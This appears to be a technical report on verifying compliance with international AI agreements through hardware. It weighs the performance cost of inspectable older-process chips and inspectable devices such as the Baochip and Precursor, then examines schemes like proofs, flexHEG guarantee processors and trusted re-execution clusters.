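The estimate assumes that moving from 12 to 3 nm makes arithmetic 14.5 times faster, through 6.7 times the density and 2.2 times the clock speed, but leaves memory bandwidth unchanged. Arithmetic limits 64 percent of the original running time, memory 26 percent and delays 10 percent, so the whole program runs only 2.9 times faster. Even if everything else took no time, the memory share would limit the speedup to a little under 4 times.

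The result depends heavily on the assumption that both chips have the same memory. On the V100, BERT spent 72 percent of its training time on arithmetic, 25 percent on memory and 3 percent on delays, and with those shares the formula gives a speedup of 3.2. If the 3 nm chip also had twice the bandwidth, the speedup would be about 5.4. Any designer with 14 times the arithmetic would want faster memory too, so 2.9 is the penalty for a 12 nm chip only if the 3 nm chip has no better memory. The formula describes real chips fairly well. It predicted that the A100 would run six benchmark programs 1.8 to 2.4 times faster than the V100, and the measured gains were 1.2 to 2.2.

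Memory also uses most of the energy when a chip does little arithmetic per byte. In Dally's 45 nm figures, reading 32 bits from external memory takes 640 picojoules, or 160 picojoules for each 8-bit weight. Multiplying by that weight and adding the result takes about 0.3 picojoules, so a chip would have to use each weight roughly 500 times before the arithmetic used as much energy as the read. These figures leave out the movement of data within the chip, and modern stacked memory is more efficient. Even so, an old process probably adds little to the energy a memory-limited task uses if the chip has good memory.

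The main difficulty for an inspectable chip may be good memory, because HBM is a stack of dies, which is hard to inspect. Separately packaged memory such as GDDR5 avoids the stack but provides less bandwidth per chip. Some of the performance penalty may therefore come from making the memory inspectable, even if the processor's older process slows it only slightly.

### Huawei's large systems

Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, has had to build AI systems without the newest processes. According to *Defying Moore*, US export controls are meant to keep China from technology at 7 nm and below. Analysts generally place Huawei's Ascend 910 on a 7 nm-class process, a generation behind the H100. Huawei is an example of how a builder can make up for an older process with more hardware, although a 7 nm-class process is still far newer than anything a verifier could inspect today.

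*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a system that joins 384 Ascend 910s and 192 ordinary processors in 16 racks, four of which hold only network switches. Each Ascend has two processor dies and eight stacks of memory in one package. Moving data between machines reduces bandwidth by under 3 percent, so software can treat the whole system almost as one large computer.

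Huawei tested it on DeepSeek-R1, a language model with 671 billion weights, after converting the model to 8-bit integers. The conversion hardly changed the model's scores on 16 benchmarks.

| Tokens per second per chip | Ascend 910 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts | 5,655 | 6,288 |
| Generating text | 1,943 | 2,172 |

In Huawei's own comparison, each Ascend package did about 90 percent of the work of an H100. The comparison is only approximate, because the H100 results came from a different team with different software, and for generating text they used larger batches and a slightly looser time limit.

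An Ascend package can do about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, judging by the paper's figures for throughput per unit of peak speed. That is about 750 trillion per die, compared with nearly 2,000 trillion for the H100's single die. Huawei closed most of the gap by putting two dies in each package and giving them plenty of memory. Together, the 384 packages have about the same peak speed as 292 H100s.

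This approach uses more silicon and electricity. The scaling estimates in *Defying Moore* imply that a 7 nm circuit draws about 1.4 times as much power as the same circuit at 5 nm, and the additional memory stacks and switches add to that. The approach also works better for total output than for quick answers. When Huawei tightened the limit on the time per token from 50 to 15 milliseconds, it had to cut the batch from 96 requests to 8, and each chip's output fell from 1,943 tokens per second to 538. Adding more chips shortens the time per token only if the software can divide the work on each token among them.

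### What older chips cost

In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in *AI Chips* that older AI chips bring total costs and slowdowns at least ten times greater than leading ones, mainly because their transistors use so much electricity. CSET judged that these costs and slowdowns made it virtually impossible to develop and deploy the most advanced AI without leading chips. According to eeNews Europe's *AI report compares 5nm and earlier node wafer costs*, CSET put the cost of a 5 nm chip at $426, with $238 for manufacture, $108 for design and $80 for packaging and testing.

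That balance between hardware and electricity costs no longer matches what buyers pay. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, gives the price of an H100 as $34,000, about 80 times CSET's figure, though that price also covers stacked memory and Nvidia's profit. Running an H100 at 700 watts for four years takes about 24,500 kilowatt-hours, or roughly $2,000 of electricity at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Older chips that used ten times the energy for the same work would need about $20,000 of electricity, but their total cost would still be lower if the chips themselves cost less than about $16,000.

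A state that made its own chips on an old process might manage that, since each wafer is cheaper. *Defying Moore* estimates that a transistor costs only twice as much at 12 nm as at 3 nm. Cooling, buildings and networking would add to the older system's cost, and the calculation assumes that the extra electricity is available. So CSET's tenfold penalty is reasonable where power is scarce, but probably too high where money is the limit and leading chips sell for far more than they cost to make.

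Epoch AI also reports that the H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100, which Nvidia introduced six years earlier at $5,700. But the P100 lacks tensor cores, so this figure overstates the penalty of using an older process.

### How hard these chips would be to inspect

None of these chips was designed for inspection. At the speed of the Bochum experiment, one electron microscope would need up to 17 months to photograph a single layer of the first TPU, the simplest of them. Infrared imaging would take under half an hour if the back of the die were bare, but the wiring would still need electrical tests.

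Some features of the TPU would help an inspector. Its multiplier grid takes up about a quarter of the die and its main memory buffer almost a third, and both consist of repeated parts, which are easier to check. The control circuits are irregular and would be a natural place for a trojan, but they occupy only 2 percent of the die. The TPU's timing is also predictable, because Google left out most of the features that ordinary processors use to guess what a program will do next. This should make unexpected activity easier to notice.

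Using more hardware to make up for an older process also gives inspectors more to check. The CloudMatrix384 contains 768 AI processor dies, 3,072 memory stacks, 448 switch chips and 192 ordinary processors. Inspecting only a sample would not be enough if a single altered switch could leak a model's weights. A chip designed for inspection would probably also need extra area for test circuits, wider spacing or simpler memory, so the penalties measured on commercial chips may understate the penalty for an inspectable one.

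## Chips built to be inspected

A few small devices prioritize inspection over speed. The best documented are a warhead detector built around a 1970s processor, a pocket computer whose owner configures its processor, and a 22 nm microcontroller (a small computer on one chip) designed for infrared inspection. They differ in how much performance they give up and in what their users can check.

### A 1970s processor for warhead inspections

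A future arms treaty may require a state to prove that an object it is about to dismantle is a real nuclear warhead. Measuring the object's radiation would help, but it would also reveal the weapon's design. Researchers have therefore proposed information barriers, devices that measure the radiation and display only "pass" or "fail". The host state must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that the host cannot rig the result. Kütt and Glaser wrote in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019) that almost thirty years of work had produced no system that satisfied both sides, because the two sides could not trust the electronics.

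Their own prototype uses the MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s, inside an Apple IIe home computer. The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, uses an 8-micron process and runs at 1 MHz. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and rebuilt it from separate transistors, so an inspector has a public reference for the whole chip.

Each gamma ray that reaches the detector produces a voltage pulse whose height depends on the ray's energy. A custom card turns the pulse into a number, and the 6502 counts how many pulses fall into each of 256 energy channels. It then merges the channels into 12 broad bins and compares them with a template recorded earlier from a trusted warhead:

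χ² = the sum over the 12 bins of (measured count − template count)² ÷ template count

If χ² is above an agreed threshold, the object fails. Kütt and Glaser used weak radioactive sources as stand-ins for warheads. They measured a valid object and one with a little added caesium 150 times each, and the χ² values of the two groups were clearly separate. The whole program is about 4,000 bytes.

The slow processor hardly affects this task. The system needs about 50 millionths of a second to process each gamma ray, and a typical inspection would produce about 2,000 rays a second, so the system would be busy only a tenth of the time. The same team's previous prototype had a faster, 866 MHz processor, but that speed would not noticeably shorten a measurement, which takes two to three minutes because the detector has to wait for 262,144 rays to arrive.

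Kütt and Glaser argue that no factory in the 1970s would have planted a trojan against a device that nobody had yet imagined. This is a good argument if the chip really is that old, but manufacturers still make the 6502, and a cheat could put a modern chip in an old package. The 6502 die measures 3.9 by 4.3 mm, which would fit about 26 million cells at the density of the 28 nm chip that the Bochum team inspected. That is enough to imitate a 6502 and hide a large amount of other circuitry.

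The chip therefore still has to be inspected, despite its age. When they published, Kütt and Glaser were still planning to compare the 6502 with its known circuit, perhaps by X-ray microscopy, or to confirm its age in some other way. Features 8 microns wide are easy to see, so the comparison should be feasible. The inspector would also have to check the memory chips, the converter that digitises the pulses and the detector's power supply.

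### A processor that its owner configures

Huang's Precursor is a pocket-sized computer for passwords and other secrets. The owner compiles its processor from published code and loads it onto an FPGA. Sutajio Kosagi, the firm behind the device, gives a clock speed of 100 MHz on its product page, *Precursor*, and describes the computing power as comparable to that of gadgets from about 15 years before the device's 2020 release. CNX Software's *Precursor is a mobile, open hardware, dual FPGA development kit (Crowdfunding)* lists a second, smaller FPGA that manages power and charging with an 18 MHz processor.

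According to a talk transcript on diyhpl.us, owners can compile the processor with a random seed, which makes it harder to insert a backdoor. The software arranges the circuit differently each time, so a factory cannot know in advance which part of the FPGA will hold, for instance, a secret key.

The owner still cannot confirm that the FPGA itself is free of trojans. Huang chose a 28 nm FPGA family from Xilinx partly because outside researchers had studied it for years. Bunnie Studios' *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security* reports that these researchers had analysed its fuses and encryption engine down to the gate level and found no secret access modes or hidden key stores. Their findings cover only the chips they examined, and a factory could still alter a later batch.

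### A microcontroller designed for infrared inspection

Baochip-1x, Huang's later chip, replaces the FPGA with fixed circuits. Bunnie Studios' *Baochip-1x* describes a main processor that runs at 350 MHz and four small ones that run at 700 MHz to handle input and output. The chip has 2 MiB of working memory and 4 MiB of permanent storage. According to Baochip's documentation, it is made with TSMC's 22 nm process, 22ULL. Huang reported in *Dabao Boards Are En Route & New BIO Tools!* (Andrew 'bunnie' H, 2026) that evaluation boards carrying the chip left the factory in June 2026.

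Bunnie Studios shows a 22 nm chip that is about 4 mm on a side, almost exactly the size of the 6502. The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, while the newer chip's working memory alone has about 100 million, assuming the usual six transistors per bit.

The package leaves the back of the silicon exposed and polished, so an owner can inspect it with IRIS. Much of what the owner can confirm concerns memory. A designer could hide a few kilobytes of memory on a chip this size without noticeably changing its area or power use, and keep it switched off until a secret sequence of commands arrived. Software could hardly find it. Huang explains in Bunnie Studios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) that even the smallest memory blocks are large compared with the camera's resolution, and that the number of blocks on the Baochip matches the published code.

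The columns of each block are also visible, because each group of columns needs its own circuits at the edge. The rows are too fine to see, so a factory that modified the memory design itself might add one. Huang is unsure whether an infrared image would expose the extra row at 22 nm. In a block that stores 1,024 numbers of 32 bits, the row would hold four more numbers, or 128 bits, which is a common length for an encryption key. He concludes that inspection reduces the amount of memory an attacker can hide, from several kilobytes to a few dozen bytes. This would stop a trojan that needs to store a program or a large amount of data, but might not stop one that only has to keep a copy of a key. Such a trojan would also need somewhere to hide the logic that uses the copy.

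Large parts of the chip remain closed. Huang has published the code for everything that computes on data, but not the designs of the internal bus, the USB circuits or the analog parts. He compares these parts to wires because whatever goes in should come out unchanged, which users can test. But he concedes that testing cannot rule out a backdoor in them, and the bus is an attractive place for one because it carries secrets.

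The Baochip also contains a second processor that its buyers can't use. Huang could not have afforded to make the chip alone, so he put his circuits into unused space on a chip that another company, Crossbar, was already making. Crossbar's version uses a proprietary Arm processor. On Huang's version, fuses turn off that processor and Crossbar's other features, and Baochip calls the disabled circuits "dead silicon". A hobbyist could reasonably accept this, but a state that wants proof that a chip contains nothing except the published design could not.

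| | 6502 system | Precursor | Baochip-1x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 8 microns | 28 nm | 22 nm |
| Clock speed | 1 MHz | 100 MHz | 350 MHz, plus four processors at 700 MHz |
| Transistors | 4,237 | Not stated | At least 100 million (estimate) |
| What a user can check | The whole circuit, against a public reference | The processor's code and how it is compiled | Memory blocks, approximate amount of logic, code for the computing parts |
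| What stays unchecked | Age and origin of the chip, supporting parts | The FPGA's own silicon | Most wiring, closed components, the disabled processor |

The Precursor and the Baochip can be compared unusually directly because the Baochip's main processor descends from the Precursor's. Moving the processor from an FPGA to fixed circuits on a slightly newer process raised its clock speed by a factor of 3.5. The newer process accounts for some of that gain, so using an FPGA, which lets owners compile the processor at home, reduces clock speed by at most a factor of about 3.5. Crowd Supply sells the Precursor for about $600 and the Baochip board for about $9, but the Precursor's price includes a screen, a keyboard and a battery.

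The Baochip has no obvious disadvantage compared with ordinary microcontrollers. In the maker's comparison of eight small boards, only one has a faster main processor, at 600 MHz, and it costs $30–35. The Baochip also has the most memory. It might have been slightly faster without the shared design, because its main processor can probably run at 400 MHz, but the maker lowered the rating because of a timing problem in the Arm processor. The low price also depends on Crossbar having paid for the masks, the patterned plates a factory uses to print each layer of a chip.

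### Why open designs use older processes

The owner of a Baochip can read its code but cannot compare an image of the chip with a public layout file, because TSMC's process design kit is secret. Factories' confidentiality agreements cover layouts as well as kits, since a layout contains the factory's own standard cells. Designers who want to publish a complete layout must therefore use old processes with open kits, which are the 130 and 180 nm processes, according to Bunnie Studios.

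Huang photographed a chip made on SkyWater's open 130 nm process and laid its design files over the infrared image. Coloured rectangles mark each cell's published position and type, so a viewer can check the positions of the dots in the image against the design. No such overlay is available for the Baochip, so its owners can only compare their chips with reference images of other Baochips that Huang's machine produces.

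Flashbots estimates that making the same chip at 130 nm instead of 28 nm can cost 20 times as much and make power or speed 5 to 10 times worse. It gives no source for these figures, but they are plausible given estimates from process data that 28 nm is about 10 times as energy-efficient and 15 to 22 times as dense. If a square millimetre costs the same at both nodes, a chip that needs 20 times the area costs 20 times as much. But an old factory may charge less per square millimetre, and the masks are cheaper, so the cost gap could be much narrower for small orders.

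The loss of density is a problem even for a small device. If area grows with the square of feature size, a 16 mm² chip at 22 nm would need about 560 mm² at 130 nm, more than two-thirds the area of an H100. According to Flashbots, open process files also tend to support memory poorly. In practice, the designer of a fully open chip would have to leave out most of the memory.

Flashbots expected a 90 nm process to open next and considered those around 28 nm realistic candidates, because factories have little left to protect there. Huang is less hopeful and estimates that open tools and processes could need more than a decade to produce economically competitive chips. Certification also discourages openness. Publishing a design can lower its rating under the standard that most secure chips follow, because a flaw scores worse when it is easier to find.

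Publishing the code still has benefits. A reader of Huang's announcement looked through the Baochip's published files and questioned Crossbar's encryption circuit, pointing out that researchers had known since 2005 how that kind of design leaks information. Huang had not reviewed the circuit and thought the reader could well be right. Imaging the chip could not have exposed this weakness.

Flashbots suggests that a factory could also share secret design files with a few chosen verifiers, who would publicly confirm that an image matches the design. A cryptographic proof could do the same without anyone having to trust the verifiers. Such proofs take a great deal of computing, but a few would be enough, since inspectors could compare later chips with the images already proved correct. However, a factory that keeps its layouts secret may be just as reluctant to approve images that match them.

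### Features that leave less room for a trojan

A designer can also make the chip itself easier to check. The wiring on a chip often runs out of room before the transistors do, so filler cells occupy most of the active area on many chips, and a factory could replace some of these cells with a trojan. One method, built-in self-authentication, fills the gaps with working gates instead, connected into a circuit that has its own test. If the factory removes some of the gates to make room for a trojan, the test should fail.

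The gates go where there was no useful logic, so the chip does not have to be larger. But they require extra wires in places where room for wiring is already scarce, and they replace filler cells that help keep the supply voltage steady. The Bochum team detected every cell that had been added in place of filler, so this method may add little to destructive inspection. It should be more useful with an infrared camera that cannot distinguish a filler cell from a gate.

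Almost every chip already has scan chains, so using them for inspection adds little hardware. The obstacle is getting access, because manufacturers keep the test patterns secret and often disable the chains permanently before sale. Signals take time to travel, so running the test at high speed limits how far away the extra gates that fake a trojan's answers can be, which leaves the inspector a smaller area to search.

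Designers can also remove places where a trojan could store information. A control circuit moves through a fixed set of states, and designers often give each state its own bit to make the circuit fast. A circuit with ten states then has ten bits, but uses only ten of their 1,024 possible combinations. A trojan could use the other 1,014 without adding any storage that might show up in an image of the chip. Numbering the states in binary takes four bits and leaves only six combinations unused, though the circuit then needs extra logic to decode the state.

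Redundancy makes an effective trojan bigger. If a chip computes a result three times in separate circuits and takes a majority vote, an attacker has to corrupt two of them or the voting circuit. Tripling the circuits requires at least three times the area and energy for the protected part, which would be too much for a whole AI chip. Protecting only the control circuits would add much less. They occupied 2 percent of Google's first TPU, so two more copies would have enlarged it by about 4 percent. However, one trigger could activate changes in all the copies, so redundancy mainly enlarges the part of a trojan that does the damage.

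These percentages come only from arithmetic, and Flashbots, which recommends several of the features, gives no measured overheads. *Microelectronics that are continuously verifiable by their users…as inspired by cryptography* (Pattengale, 2023), a presentation from Sandia National Laboratories, lists priced options for "performance vs verifiability" as one sign that the field has succeeded. Nobody can set those prices until finished chips have been measured.

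### Packages that are easier to X-ray

Packages, which have larger features than chips, can also be designed for inspection. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (Yahyaei, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes spacing rules for packages that join AI processors to stacked memory. Each rule gives a distance as a multiple of the X-ray machine's resolution, R. The wires inside the package should be at least 3R apart, the small solder balls that connect the dies (bumps) about 50R, and the vertical connections through the silicon at least 75R. At a resolution of half a micron, these distances are 1.5, 25 and 37.5 microns.

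Wider spacing means fewer connections. Increasing the distance between bumps from 20 to 25 microns, for example, removes 36 percent of the connections per unit of area, which also removes a good part of the bandwidth to memory. The rules also depend on a sharp image. The factory X-ray set-up that Yahyaei and colleagues simulated has a resolution of about 7 microns, at which the 50R rule would require bumps 350 microns apart, but the bumps in their test design were only 20 to 40 microns apart.

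The rules are examples, not tested limits. To develop them further, Yahyaei and colleagues ran about 40 simulations with a defect in one bump and checked whether it stood out from the normal ones. They were looking for accidental faults in packages, and a trojan inside a die would be much smaller. If their 3R rule also held for wires on a chip, a laboratory machine with a resolution of 75 to 80 nm would require a pitch of about 225 to 240 nm. The tightest pitch on a 28 nm process is about 100 nm, so a designer would have to pack the wires much less densely to suit that machine.

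### Inspection and tamper protection

The prover keeps the trusted part, so the part has to resist tampering after it passes inspection. Protecting it from tampering conflicts with keeping it inspectable. Manufacturers commonly protect secure chips with epoxy or a mesh of fine wires that detects cutting, but Flashbots points out that neither can cover the back of a chip that an infrared camera has to see. The Baochip has a mesh, presumably on the front, and leaves its back bare. Bunnie Studios warns that for some packages, an attacker who probes through the back may extract keys within hours without destroying the chip.

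States could certainly afford such attacks. Bunnie Studios describes tamper resistance as largely unsolved and estimates that a laboratory with a few million dollars' worth of equipment has a good chance of recovering a key from almost any permanent storage. Once the laboratory has worked out where a chip model stores its key, extracting the key from each further chip of that model takes days and costs tens of thousands of dollars.

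Precursor deals with the conflict by arriving unsealed, so that the owner can inspect it before sealing it. After the inspection, the owner has the device generate its own key, fits a metal lid, pours epoxy through the holes and lays a hand-drawn picture on tissue paper into the wet epoxy. Anyone who later breaks in has to damage the picture.

In 2020, researchers published a way to decrypt the FPGA's configuration through its debugging port, and Huang's team found that the suggested fix did not work. Precursor's resistance to tampering is therefore only as strong as the glue over that port and the storage chip. Huang expects a well-equipped attacker would mill through the circuit board from behind and extract the secrets within hours. The attack destroys the device, so the owner would notice. In an AI agreement, however, the attacker might be the owner, and the verifier would notice only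 by visiting or by seeing that the device has stopped responding.

Sealing a chip also prevents further inspection. As Flashbots notes, a second verifier can confirm that the seal is intact but not that the chip underneath was clean. Two states would probably have to inspect and seal each chip together, and they could not image it again after delivery. Scan chains have the same problem, since a circuit that reads every register can also read secrets. Bunnie Studios suggests letting users run the scan once and then permanently disable it with a fuse.

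A physically unclonable function (PUF) might protect a chip without covering it. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* describes PUFs as circuits that derive a key from tiny random differences between chips, so that the key doesn't have to be kept in permanent storage and probing should destroy it. Flashbots thinks a PUF that reacts to damage on the back of the silicon could work alongside infrared inspection, but lists finding a suitable design as an open problem. A factory might also make the key easier to guess by altering the doping, a change IRIS cannot detect.

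### The distance from AI workloads

The Baochip is the fastest of the three devices. If its five processors each completed one operation in every clock cycle, it would perform

350 million + 4 × 700 million ≈ 3.2 billion operations per second

An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, roughly 630,000 times as many as the Baochip. The real gap is larger, because the Baochip's four small processors often need more than one cycle per instruction. Memory is just as limiting, since the Baochip's working memory could hold about two million 8-bit weights and DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion.

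The manufacturing process accounts for very little of this gap. Google's first TPU, made on the slightly older 28 nm process, could perform up to 92 trillion operations per second, about 29,000 times the Baochip's figure. The TPU was up to 20 times larger and consisted mostly of multipliers and memory, while the Baochip's processors take up a few percent of a small die. A 16 mm² chip with arithmetic packed as densely as the TPU's could perform about 4.5 trillion operations per second. It would still be about 450 times slower than an H100, mainly because the H100 is 50 times larger. None of these projects has tried to build such a chip.

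## Designs that keep the fast chip outside the trusted part

A chip like the Baochip could never do a data centre's work, but a slow chip may be able to check some of it. In the designs in this section, nobody inspects the fast chips, and the performance penalty applies only to the simpler or better-trusted hardware that checks their results.

### Checking a proof instead of repeating the work

Wahby and colleagues worked out a design of this kind in 2016. An untrusted factory makes a fast chip on a modern process, and a trusted factory makes a slow one on an old process. The fast chip produces a proof that each of its results is correct, and the slow chip checks the proof. This makes sense only if the two chips together use fewer resources than the slow chip would need to do the whole computation.

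The computation has to consist of additions and multiplications of whole numbers that wrap round at a large prime. It also has to be arranged in layers, each of which uses only the results of the one before. The check then runs backwards from the output:

1. The fast chip sends its output. The slow chip combines all the output numbers into a single value, using random weights.
2. The fast chip has to show that this value follows from the previous layer. It does so over a series of rounds (28 for a layer of 16,384 operations). In each round it sends three numbers, and the slow chip checks that they agree with the round before and replies with a new random number.
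3. The rounds end with a claim about one value that combines the results of the previous layer. The chips repeat step 2 for that layer, and so on back to the inputs.
4. The slow chip has the inputs, so it computes the last value itself. It accepts the output only if the two values match.

If the output is wrong, the fast chip has to keep sending false values to support it, and the random numbers make it very unlikely that any of them goes undetected. For 20 layers of 16,384 operations and a prime near 2^61, the chance that a wrong output passes is below one in a million billion. This holds whatever the factory did to the fast chip. But the proof covers only correctness, and a trojan could still leak data or stop the chip from working. Wahby and colleagues therefore assume that the fast chip can communicate only with the slow one.

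Their cost formulas show how little work the slow chip saves. Suppose half the operations in the example are multiplications, which use nearly all the energy. Doing the computation directly takes about 164,000 multiplications. Checking it takes the slow chip about 100,000, mostly to process the inputs and outputs, while producing the proof takes the fast chip about 64 million. The pair therefore saves energy only if

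64 million × energy per multiplication on the fast chip < 64,000 × energy per multiplication on the slow chip

so the fast chip has to be about 1,000 times as energy-efficient. Wahby and colleagues compared a 7 nm chip with a 350 nm one, for which their cube rule gives a ratio of 125,000. The rough physical estimates for a 2 nm chip are a ratio of 8 over 28 nm and 80 over 130 nm. At a ratio of 80, the pair would use more than five times as much energy as a 130 nm chip working alone, and at a ratio of 8 it would use 50 times as much as a 28 nm chip. This particular proof system therefore could not rescue a 28 or 130 nm chip from its penalty, though a system with cheaper proofs might.

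Even with the wider gap, the design paid off for few computations. One was the number theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform used in some cryptography. The pair performed about as well as a lone 350 nm chip on 1,024 numbers and two to three times better on larger inputs. For 8,192 numbers, computing the transform took 17,000 microjoules on the slow chip and 150 on the fast one. The pair also did about twice as well as the lone chip on an elliptic curve operation, also from cryptography, when it handled several hundred cases at once. Programs with many comparisons, or with ordinary computer integers, grow so much when a designer rewrites them in the required form that the saving disappears.

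These figures come from circuit synthesis, simulation and a cost model, since Wahby and colleagues did not manufacture the chips. They also leave out precomputation. The slow chip needs a fresh set of precomputed values for every check, and preparing a set takes more work than the computation being checked. Wahby and colleagues spread this work over thousands of slow chips that share the same values, which arrive on encrypted hard drives. At 10,000 checks a second, a 10-terabyte drive lasts about a day. In *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (2017), Wahby and several co-authors acknowledge that the earlier calculations left out precomputation.

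### Proofs for neural networks in 2026

Neural networks are partly suited to such proofs. Most of their work is matrix multiplication, which consists of additions and multiplications, but they also use comparisons and other functions that are awkward to prove. Cankaya reviews several proof systems built for neural networks in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies catastrophic risks from AI. The proof systems produce zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a result is correct without revealing the model's weights. A treaty would need this secrecy, which the 2016 design does not provide.

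One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove that a language model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. Running the model on those tokens takes about 53 trillion operations, which would take the A100 a sixth of a second at half its peak 8-bit speed. The proof takes roughly 5,000 times as long as running the model. An earlier system, ZKML, needed a terabyte of memory and about an hour on 128 processor cores to produce a proof for a model with only 81 million weights. According to a survey that Cankaya cites, specialised hardware should make proofs 10 to 100 times faster.

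Proving every answer would take too much computation, but a verifier could ask for proofs of a random sample. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day. If 100 of those GPUs only produced proofs, they could prove about 11,000 answers a day from a model with 13 billion weights. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.028 percent of the day's requests broke the rules.

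Cankaya expects each proof for a model 100 times larger to need only ten times as much computation, because the computation zkLLM needed for a proof grew with roughly the square root of model size. This may be optimistic, because the model's arithmetic grows in proportion to its size. If the computation for a proof eventually did the same, each proof would need 100 times as much.

The verifier can check proofs on its own computer, so neither side needs an inspectable chip for the heavy computation. But AI chips round their results at every step, while the proofs work with whole numbers, and reproducing the exact rounding inside a proof is still an open problem. A proof also shows only that a particular answer is correct, not that the machines did nothing else, so the verifier still needs an independent record of what went into and came out of them.

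### A guarantee processor beside each AI chip

Wahby and colleagues mention the simpler alternative of rerunning the work later on a trusted processor, but they leave it for others to study. The AI proposals rely heavily on this idea.

Petrie and Aarne's proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), puts a small "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip and surrounds both with a tamper-resistant enclosure. In the most robust version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through a component called an interlock. The guarantee processor reads this traffic, compares it with the work the chip's owner has declared, and can recompute some of the results. It also controls the encryption keys, so the AI chip can exchange data only with approved chips. If the work complies with the rules, the guarantee processor signs a certificate of compliance that reveals nothing else about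 the model.

Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be able to check one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. The B200, a Blackwell chip, can do about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, so one unit does about 26 trillion. At the density and efficiency of Google's first TPU, a 28 nm chip with that speed would measure at most 93 mm² and draw about 22 watts. It would be small compared with the B200 but hard to inspect, because at the speed of the Bochum experiment, one electron microscope would need nearly five months to photograph a single layer. A slower guarantee processor could be smaller, but it would have to check less of the work.

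Encryption is more demanding because it has to keep up with all the traffic. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it takes about 75 operations per byte. Encrypting an H100's traffic would therefore take 0.5 percent of the chip's computing capacity for its connection to the wider network, 3 percent for its direct links to other AI chips (NVLink) and 11 percent for its memory. If a 28 nm interlock used eight times as much energy per operation as the H100, it would draw about 4, 27 and 91 percent of the H100's power, respectively. Dedicated encryption circuits should use much less. Even so, an old process looks practical only for the network connection, since Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers might accept an extra cost of 1–2 percent normally and 5 percent if regulations required it.

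They suggest replacing the network card, which would also let owners fit the device to existing AI chips. If it were built into new chips instead, Petrie and Aarne's estimates imply that those chips would take roughly four to eight years to displace older ones. But only the data that leave a server normally pass through its network card, so the device would miss most of what the chips inside exchange.

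With flexHEG, both states have to trust the guarantee processor and the enclosure, but not the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne propose using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and taking a majority vote. The enclosure may be the weaker part. It has to let up to 1,200 watts of heat escape from each AI chip, and Petrie and Aarne think state attackers could probably defeat the best enclosures available now.

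### Moving the checks to a separate cluster

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes separating verification hardware from AI hardware, because a chip that must provide both speed and security has to trade one against the other. A flaw in an AI chip's security features may also be impossible to repair, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A separate checking device can be slower, come from a different factory and be replaced more cheaply.

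In one scheme, the prover declares what work its chips have done. Network taps, devices that copy the data on a cable, record a random sample of the traffic between the chips. A "trusted cluster" then re-runs random pieces of the declared work to see whether it gets the same results. Power meters and other sensors estimate the total amount of computing, which could reveal undeclared work.

The trusted cluster could avoid the performance penalty because the two states don't have to trust the same hardware. The verifier supplies, guards and operates the chips. The prover controls the room around them, including every cable, screen and person that leaves it, so the prover's secrets stay inside even if the chips are malicious. A verifier with access to leading-node chips that it trusts could use them in the cluster without letting the prover inspect them.

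A verifier may want to use the same type of chip as the prover to get comparable results, but the prover's suppliers might have put trojans in it. Baker and colleagues suggest having the prover adapt its code to the verifier's own chips. Another option is emulation, in which a trusted chip imitates the prover's chip step by step. One of the 18 experts they interviewed estimated that emulation would cost around 10,000 times as much as running the original.

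Both states would still have to vet the taps and sensors, because these stay in the prover's data centre and collect measurements for the verifier. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning them and taking apart a random sample, so this design still needs inspectable electronics, though much simpler ones than an AI chip. Tapping every link between AI chips would be difficult, because some of the networking hardware is in the same package as the chips. Baker and colleagues also expect the measurements to be too imprecise to detect a small share of undeclared computing. This limitation matters more as developers learn to train capable models with less computing.

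### Cross-checks in place of shared trust

Cankaya tries to eliminate the electronics that both sides have to trust. The design relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. Nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data with the same hash, so a prover that has sent one can't change the data afterwards. The process has four steps:

1. An optical splitter copies all traffic between a group of AI servers and the outside world. A tap that the verifier trusts hashes the copy.
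2. The hashes leave through a converter that the prover controls, which turns the light into an electrical signal and back again to remove anything hidden in its colour or timing. The prover computes the same hashes to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The tap receives a copy of the converter's output, to confirm that the prover changed nothing.
3. The prover stores the original data. Later the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the prover has to produce data that match them.
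4. Three small clusters in a sealed-off part of the prover's data centre re-run the work and check it against the rules. The prover trusts one of them, the verifier another and a third party the last. A result leaves the room only if all three agree.

The trusted chips in these clusters can be simple because they can pass the heavy arithmetic to an ordinary AI chip. They send it the inputs but not the answer the prover claimed, so a compromised chip cannot just repeat that answer. This would fail if a manufacturer loyal to the prover had put the same trojan in both the prover's chips and the chips that re-run the work, because both would give the same wrong answer. Re-running a few cases entirely on trusted hardware would guard against that.

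Both states still need to inspect some parts of the system, but those parts contain no digital logic. A splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. The other shared parts are one-way optical links and the enclosures that block hidden signals. The states also need guards and cameras to prevent anyone from swapping equipment or bypassing the taps. Some leakage would remain, but Cankaya considers it realistic to keep hidden channels below the kilobit-per-second range. One kilobit per second would carry about 60 tokens a second at 17 bits each, enough for a few covert users but far too little for a large service.

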